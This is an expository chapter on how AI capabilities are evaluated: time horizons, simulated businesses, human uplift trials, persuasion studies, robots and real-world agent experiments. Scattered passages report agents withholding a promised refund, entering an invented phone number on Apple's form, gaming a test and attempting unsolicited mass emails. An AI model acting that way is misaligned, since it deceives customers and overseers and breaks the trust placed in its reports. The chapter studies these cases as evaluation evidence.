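The tendency to answer too early also appears in question answering with document search. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), 44% of the assistants' turns attempted an answer and 41% asked for clarification. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that developers can largely close the gap by training a model to answer a gradual conversation as it would answer one complete message. The only answers in that training came from the model itself, so it evidently had the ability already but lacked the habit of using it in gradual conversations. The two formats give different results for such a model because one measures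 what it can do with a complete request and the other measures how it behaves while a request is still incomplete.

### How METR measures time horizons

Most jobs don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, sets out the method:

1. People with the right expertise do a set of software and reasoning tasks, and METR records how long they take.
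2. AI agents attempt the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate its chance of success on a task of a given length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR can read off an 80% horizon in the same way.

The curve has the form

P(t) = σ(b(log h − log t))

where t is the human working time, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve. This is the psychologists' formula for a test item again, with the human time as the measure of difficulty. A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the agent works for four hours, since it may finish much sooner than a person would.

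In early 2025, the best models completed almost every task that took people less than four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. Over the previous six years, the 50% horizon, the length of task (in human time) that models complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months. The rate depends partly on how METR counts human time. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled in less than three months. METR suspects that this is partly because the human times for those problems leave out the time spent getting to know the code, and that time makes up a larger share of a short task.

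### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate would halve with each additional h minutes:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI agents might fail at a constant rate during a task, and so have a half-life like a radioactive substance. METR's November 2025 estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 allow a rough check. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 32% of that, or about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

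The model was therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate implies, and the same comparison suggests it was more reliable on long ones. A curve through METR's two estimates gives it a 31% chance of completing a task of about 19 hours, compared with 6% at a constant rate. This pattern would arise if mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks. For example, the model may complete a familiar 19-hour task but fail an unfamiliar half-hour one. Longer tasks may also leave more time to find and repair mistakes, which could contribute to the pattern.

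One model is weak evidence, however, and its 50% horizon was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the lower end, a constant rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which isn't far from METR's estimate of 27 minutes. It is safer to conclude only that assuming a constant rate is an unreliable way to calculate an 80% horizon from a 50% horizon. An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five would do better to look for a reported 80% horizon.

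### Why the tasks ran out

METR can locate a model's time horizon only if the model fails a fair number of the longer tasks. If it completes nearly all of them, its success rate might fall to 50% just beyond the longest task or far beyond it. In May 2026, METR said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because the estimate then depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated.

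Longer tasks take a lot of work to add, because skilled people have to do them first. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of expert work, and METR would need many such tasks to fit a curve. A program also has to be able to score the result, which rules out much of the work that takes people a week.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of interface on which METR measured it. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents' horizons for operating a computer visually are 10 to 100 times shorter than their horizons for text. An agent that can complete a day's programming might therefore fail at a few minutes of clicking through forms.

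### Months in a simulated business

Another way to test long work is to have an agent run something continuously and see whether it keeps doing the job well. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave models a simulated vending machine and $500. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each job is easy, but a full run covers months of simulated time and more than 20 million tokens.

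Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, assume its stock had arrived and then act on that belief for days. Some agents began writing long, irrelevant complaints and rarely returned to the business. The researchers found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which the model's memory filled up. This suggests that the agents' earlier mistakes mattered more than the length of the record, but nobody has tested that in this setting by replacing a faulty record with a correct one.

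Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, compared with about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents can now evidently run the business for the simulated year without losing track of it, though an average doesn't show how often a run still goes wrong.

A profit in the simulation is weaker evidence about a real business, partly because the simulated world pauses while the agent thinks. An agent that makes good decisions slowly scores the same as one that makes them quickly, so the test can't show whether either could keep up with real customers.

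The tester can also restart the simulation after a ruinous mistake. Repeated runs help measure reliability, but a business owner with a single shop cares about the worst run as well as the average.

People who adapt are the hardest part to simulate, because the designer has to decide their responses in advance. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised one customer a refund and then chose not to pay it, which saved money. In the simulation, an unpaid refund has only the consequences that the designer included. Real customers can dispute the charge, warn other people or demand refunds that they aren't owed, and the agent would have to deal with the effects for the rest of the year.

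## Abilities that depend on people or physical materials

Researchers can test a system with real people instead of simulated customers, or have someone use its advice on real materials. These tests matter because a correct answer doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A patient can settle on a different illness after a chatbot suggests the right one, and a cook can burn a sauce while following a correct recipe.

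### How a human uplift study works

A *human uplift study* compares people working with an AI system to people working without it. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), call such studies the gold standard for measuring how useful a model is to scientists. A typical study works like this:

1. The researchers assign each participant at random to a treatment group or a control group.
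2. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. The treatment group can use an AI system, while the control group usually has only the internet.
3. The researchers measure a real outcome, such as whether a participant's program works, preferably without knowing which group the participant was in.
4. They compare the two groups' results.

If participants could choose their own group, the most motivated or skilled might all choose the AI system, and their results would make it look more useful than it is. The control group shows what people would have achieved without the AI system. If 60% of people who use a chatbot fill in a tax form correctly, the chatbot has helped only if fewer would have done so without it.

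These studies are expensive because they need many people. If a proportion p of each group succeeds and each group has n members, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly

±1.96 √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With two groups of 75 people and half of each group succeeding, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their success rates is 16 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many people.

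It is also hard to keep the control group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines now include AI-written text, and that participants may use commercial chatbots at home or exchange tips with the other group. Another difficulty is that "uplift" can mean finishing more often, finishing sooner or getting further before failing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, therefore recommends measuring success at several points and recording how people use the system, instead of relying on a single yes-or-no result.

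### Medical advice that patients don't use

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions a patient should consider.

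The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to act as patients, decide how to respond and name the conditions they were considering. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or to join a control group, which could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the models received a complete scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

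The conversations reveal where the information went missing.

| At least one relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary details, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

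An even larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The scoring may exaggerate the gap a little, because an answer counted if it included any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

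The participants were not solely to blame, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Doctors interview them for this reason. A static test that gives the model the full scenario can't show whether it would ask about what a patient left out.

Tests without human users did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. Simulated patients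 and real people also identified conditions most often in different scenarios.

The study is itself limited because its participants weren't ill and its models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, though higher exam scores wouldn't be evidence that they do. The failure of the simulated patients is also a reason for some caution about the multi-message experiments in the previous section, which used simulated users too.

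### Laboratory work by beginners

Laboratory work requires skill with equipment and materials, whereas in medicine the user only has to make a decision. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five biology tasks to complete without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The staff assessing the results didn't know who had used a model.

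The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or more than 22,000 hours in total across all participants. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, so the treatment changed while the researchers were still measuring its effect.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

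Hong and colleagues combine the results from all five tasks and estimate that models multiply the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore modestly reduce that chance, leave it unchanged or substantially increase it. People with models also got further before failing, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

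This effect is much weaker than the models' written test scores might suggest, since the best models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models also made mistakes, especially on one of the core tasks. Some skills are easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

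The result is different when beginners only have to write answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). As in the medical study, models working alone often did better than the people using them.

The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because a ratio depends on how well the control group does. On one task in the laboratory trial, 55% of the control group succeeded, so models could have improved the success rate by a factor of 1.8 at most. Still, the contrast is what we would expect if models help beginners more with knowing what to do than with doing it. A proper test would give the same participants both written and practical tasks.

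### Written plans as a cheaper substitute

Few organisations can afford a trial of this size for every new model. AISI's long-form tasks are meant to be a cheaper substitute. The model has to write complete instructions for a scientific project, such as making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. An expert would need several hours to write a good answer. Another language model grades the instructions from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by experts, and a score of 5 or more means the plan contains everything essential.

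Scores on a long-form task predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory only if the automatic grader agrees with experts and people succeed more often with plans that experts rate highly.

AISI reports that the grader's scores correlated strongly with experts' scores after several rounds of revising the rubric. But when experts checked a small sample of petunia plans that the grader had passed, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. A common reason was that the grader had accepted a general description where the rubric required the plan to name a particular component. The experts applied the rubric strictly, so some of those plans might still have worked.

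There is hardly any evidence on whether good plans lead to success in the laboratory. Pencharz and colleagues, writing about models from late 2024, say this is unclear because a written task leaves out trial and error, and a scientist's main difficulty may be working out why an experiment failed. Settling the question would require uplift studies with several models, to see whether the models that wrote the best plans also helped people most. These studies would be expensive at first, but if the best planners did help most, testers could rely on written tasks more often.

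### Programmers who felt faster

In programming, the people using AI can be experts who are able to judge its output. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by METR, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random for each task whether its programmer could use AI. Each person therefore worked under both conditions, which reduces the effect of differences in skill between programmers. The measure was

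S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saves time.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large savings. The researchers don't claim that AI slows programmers down in general, since these programmers knew their projects unusually well and the projects had high standards. One plausible cause of the slowdown is that AI-written changes needed considerable work before a maintainer could merge them, as METR found separately.

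METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that this time AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

The control condition had also become harder to maintain. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Programmers who worked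 on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

This problem may also have affected the first trial, at least slightly. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

Asking people how much time they save is much cheaper, but the first trial gives reason to distrust their answers. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions.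 It found public results for only two and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### Persuasion through a text channel

An AI system can persuade someone in an online chat using only text. But persuasion is a change in the other person, so the transcript alone can't show whether it happened.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much conversations changed people's opinions in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, ordinary people moved opinions by an average of 4.7 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by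 8.3. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI systems' advantage depended on the interface and seems to have come mostly from longer, faster replies. They sent 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters sent 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did exactly as well as debaters who had spent a further eight hours training against them.

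The likely reason is that a wider channel allows more claims. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked the change in opinion. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were poor at telling them apart. The researchers could discover the link between the number of claims and opinion change only by measuring real opinions, and it might not hold for a system trained to produce as many claims as possible, so counting claims is not a reliable substitute for recruiting people.

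Participants can change a rating on a form without giving anything up, so the researchers also tested whether they would give up money. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

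Most of these effects faded. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers and spent many minutes reading their messages, so a voter who can leave the chat at any time might respond differently. The canvassers presumably work mostly by speaking to people, so the experiment doesn't show who would raise more money on a doorstep.

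### Robots that plan and robots that grasp

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine the senses and muscles but much less time to refine abstract reasoning. People underestimate how much computation walking needs because they are so good at it that it feels easy. If Moravec was right, a high score on a written test is weak evidence of the physical skills that Harnad wanted to include in a test of intelligence.

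In many current robots, a language model decides what to do and another model turns each decision into movements of the joints and gripper, so testers can examine planning and movement separately. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planner. Its wheeled robot had no arms, so a language model could control it with simple commands such as driving a certain distance, taking a photo or sending a message. The robot had six tasks related to delivering butter in an office, including finding the right package and waiting until the recipient had taken it.

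The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Three people who operated the robot remotely, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the tasks, averaged 95%. The tools were therefore adequate, and most of the models' failures must have come from how they used them. Every model failed all its attempts at a task in which the robot had to notice that the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map and ask where they were. In another task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later. Each model made only five attempts at each task, so small differences between the models mean little, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

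A written test can check part of the planner's job without moving a robot. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, recorded 85 situations from a real robot and asked four language models to choose from a fixed list of actions. One combined instruction was to choose only object 4, exclude object 2 and never inspect object 3. Three of the models sometimes got a combined instruction wrong even though they had followed each of its parts correctly on its own. The test can reveal a bad decision, but it doesn't measure whether the robot could carry out a good one.

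Testing how well a system carries out physical actions requires a robot that handles objects. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) uses a low-cost robot for tasks that are harder to carry out than to understand, such as moving a pen and placing it precisely. *τ0-VLA* (2026) tests both understanding and movement. On a laundry task, one system sometimes failed to lift a T-shirt and another drove into the foot of the bed. On a task of tidying a make-up table, the instruction changed while the scene stayed the same, so a robot could not work out what to do from the scene alone. A robot that picked up the wrong object had probably misunderstood the instruction, while one that chose the right object but needed several attempts to grip it had a problem with movement.

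## Tests run in the real world

Beginners in a laboratory trial and robots on a test course handle real materials, but researchers choose their tasks and supply the equipment. An agent that runs a business or publishes software must also deal with people and services outside the experiment. A website may change its login page, or a customer may lie about what the last order cost. Some researchers now give agents this kind of work and study records of what the agents did.

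Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed an early version of the idea in 2023. He suggested giving an AI system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, with very little human help. The system would have to find a product, negotiate with manufacturers and attract customers, and it couldn't look up the answer. But the amount earned is a crude measure, because a system could also reach $1 million through luck or fraud.

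### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues use the term *open-world evaluation* for a close study of an agent on one or a few long, realistic tasks. They classify tests by five questions:

- Does the test involve live users, services or platforms, or does it take place in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from them?
- Would the task take a person days or weeks?
- Are there few enough tasks for researchers to examine each attempt closely?
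- May people step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested?
- Does the result come mainly from reading the agent's logs, or from an average score?

A test can count even if not all five answers match. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, Claude agents wrote a C compiler in a sandbox. Anthropic used agents in a real setting to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, but its main purpose was to fix the flaws. The group would count such work as an evaluation only if someone systematically documented the agent's part in it and published the account.

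They place open-world evaluations at the end of a gradient that starts with single questions and moves through open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that check only the outcome (such as SWE-bench), and agent benchmarks whose designers also read the logs (such as METR's). Towards the open-world end, testers learn more about each attempt but can run fewer of them.

Testing in the real world is useful because benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. They can overstate it because developers train models on very similar tasks. Harbor, a leading platform for running agent benchmarks, is also a platform for training agents. Benchmarks can also reward habits that are harmful elsewhere. A model that always guesses will score better on multiple-choice medical questions than one that leaves doubtful questions blank, but a doctor would be worse off with the model that guesses.

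Benchmarks can understate ability when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. Few testers can afford hundreds of attempts at $1,000 each, so benchmark tasks also tend to be short and cheap. An average score is the wrong measure for a government that wants early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions, because those abilities may soon become common.

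### An agent publishes an iPhone app

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to publish a simple app in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming, which many benchmarks already test, than in the steps that follow. A developer has to obtain signing certificates, put a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots, complete Apple's compliance forms and answer any objections from its reviewers.

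The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a harness suited to long-running tasks. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers told it that this was a test and that they would count unnecessary requests for human help, but that it could freely hand obstacles such as CAPTCHAs to a human. They spent about eight hours and $50 of computing preparing the environment. They also did two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple and exposed several faults in the setup.

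In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000 in total. Development and submission cost $25, and almost all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

People intervened five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's rules or the setup. For example, Apple deliberately blocks simulated clicks on sensitive windows, such as those for approving a two-factor login, so a person had to handle them. The harness also crashed once and needed a restart, and the researchers had to approve the app's release. The other intervention was the agent's fault. It couldn't find the Apple developer login details that the researchers had given it earlier. After it asked for help and a team member suggested reusing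 them, it found a stored access key that let it continue without logging in.

The agent made another mistake that nobody noticed at the time. On Apple's form, it entered a phone number reserved for use in fiction. It could have asked the researchers for a real number, as it had for the login details. They suspect that telling the agent they would count its requests for help may have encouraged it to invent one.

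An outcome-only score would have recorded a success and missed the invented phone number and the lost login details. It would also have missed that the agent, partway through the wait and without any instruction, began delegating the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400. On the other hand, a benchmark that allowed no human help might have recorded a failure because of a window that Apple designed to keep software out.

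Apple's review was lenient, since the app passed with a sound switch that does nothing and an App Store screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. The researchers still warned Apple four weeks before they published the result. A spammer could set up such an agent once and then use it to submit thousands of apps.

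### Three versions of a shop

Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending machine, and it worked with Anthropic to see whether the results would carry over to a real business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first attempt, in the spring of 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, so this version was only partly open to the outside world.

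The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. An employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

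On 31 March it reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a more successful business with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The business used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, which always had access to the cost of each item. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was to make the agent check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer.

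A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

Employees kept putting the agents in new situations. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. According to Kapoor and colleagues, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent to give its stock away. The designer of a simulation is unlikely to have thought of all these situations.

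The third version is an ordinary shop on a San Francisco street. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. The $100,000 matches the sum Suleyman had suggested. Luna hired two full-time workers, although Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

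etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget was left after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about as much. These figures can't be the full accounts, because spending from the budget and the takings came to only about $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI would use up about $57,500 of that, leaving almost nothing for stock and wages. Andon Labs presumably pays some of the bills separately, so the real loss is probably larger than the fall in the budget.

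The shop has revealed most about how Luna, the AI agent, manages people. etailment reports that Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, and that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, and adds that the case illustrates how much trouble agents have acting without a direct prompt. This weakness wouldn't appear in a benchmark, because every task there starts with a prompt.

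Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It then tried to deal with spoiling tomatoes by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Mona would probably have answered a written question about either purchase correctly, but at the café nobody asked about the eggs until they had arrived.

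### AI Village and the C compiler

The shops each had one main goal, while the agents in AI Village pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity, organising an in-person event, or finding newsletter subscribers. The agents share a chat, and each has its own computer. A group called AI Digest has run the project since April 2025, and Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 a year.

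The agents built word games and launched the newsletter, and the models of late 2025 could keep a project going for weeks. The agents also invented facts, got stuck in unproductive loops and failed at basic tasks that involved clicking through a website. Agents once tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A sandbox would have had no strangers to receive them, so the test's designers would have had to decide in advance to watch for spam in order to notice it.

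The C compiler was a more orderly project. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a processor can run, and much basic software, including the Linux operating system, is written in C. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents wrote one from scratch in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can compile Linux for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of a demanding set of standard tests.

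Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, writes that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, was generally impressed by the compiler. Other people complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, without extra setup. GCC, the standard free compiler, produced more efficient programs even with its optimisations switched off.

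Kapoor and colleagues think the two sides were judging different things. The project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks towards a well-specified goal, but weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for general use. At around 100,000 lines, the agents' repairs began to break parts that had worked, a limit that a test on small programs couldn't have found.

### How much a single run can prove

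These projects are useful evidence even though most of them consist of one attempt. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, measuring average performance requires a large sample, but finding out what is possible does not. For example, an agent that has published an app once has shown that agents can do so.

A single successful run is weak evidence of reliability, as the researchers acknowledge. An agent that can publish an app only once in 20 attempts would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in a single run. The researchers recommend reporting the success rate over many attempts, or for a given amount of money, where testers can afford it.

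Small samples also make it almost impossible to rank models, because two runs of the same agent can differ by more than two different agents do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that open-world evaluations should be used to describe what an agent can do, and benchmarks to compare agents. The results from Anthropic's shop, for example, don't establish that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better shopkeeper than Sonnet 3.7, because Anthropic changed the instructions and tools along with the model, and its customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

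Human help is a more serious problem because it can decide the result. In one project in the group's survey, researchers asked agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. The agents failed and gamed the test when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. Kapoor and colleagues defend helping an agent past incidental obstacles, provided that testers record every intervention and the reason for it. A full record lets readers judge the help, but it doesn't settle which obstacles are incidental. Kapoor and colleagues admit that blaming the crash in their own experiment on the infrastructure was a judgement call, and someone who wants to leave an agent unattended would count that crash as a failure.

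These tests can't be repeated under the same conditions, because the world keeps changing. Apple may alter its review process, and the internet contains more examples and hints every month, including published accounts of these experiments. If an agent does better next year, it may have improved or it may have found the answer online. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks with internet access have the same problem, and that benchmarks without internet access avoid it by being less realistic. That is a fair defence of the method, but a series of open-world evaluations still can't replace a benchmark as a measure of progress. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) says the group plans a new experiment every one to two months. New tasks will extend the range of evidence but won't show a trend on any one task.

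The people who run these experiments usually write the only account of them, and some have a product to promote. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in Andon Labs' shop except marketing for the company. Andon Labs says it wants to learn how much autonomy an AI system can responsibly have. It could have both aims, and the shop's reported losses at least suggest that the company isn't hiding all its bad results.

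Publishing the evidence is a better safeguard than trusting the experimenter. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet services company, used Claude to recreate a popular web framework for $1,100 and reported that the copy covered 94% of the original's functions. Outsiders then examined it and found security problems. By contrast, OpenAI's account of an agent that worked for 25 hours on a design tool gives outsiders little to check. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of the app experiment, but they found that almost every earlier evaluation lacked public logs, a record of interventions, a report of cost alongside capability, or a clear statement of what it measured. The objection therefore still applies to most existing evidence, although future experimenters could answer it. Even when logs are public, those of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so readers may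 miss the important line.

### Capability and conduct

The app experiment produced findings about both the agent's capability and its conduct, meaning how it behaves while it does the work. The agent was able to get an app published, but it gave Apple a false phone number. One success is enough to show that an agent can do something, but an employer who wants to know that an agent won't lie on official forms needs evidence that it does so never or very rarely.

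Absence is expensive to establish. Suppose that an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no misconduct in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

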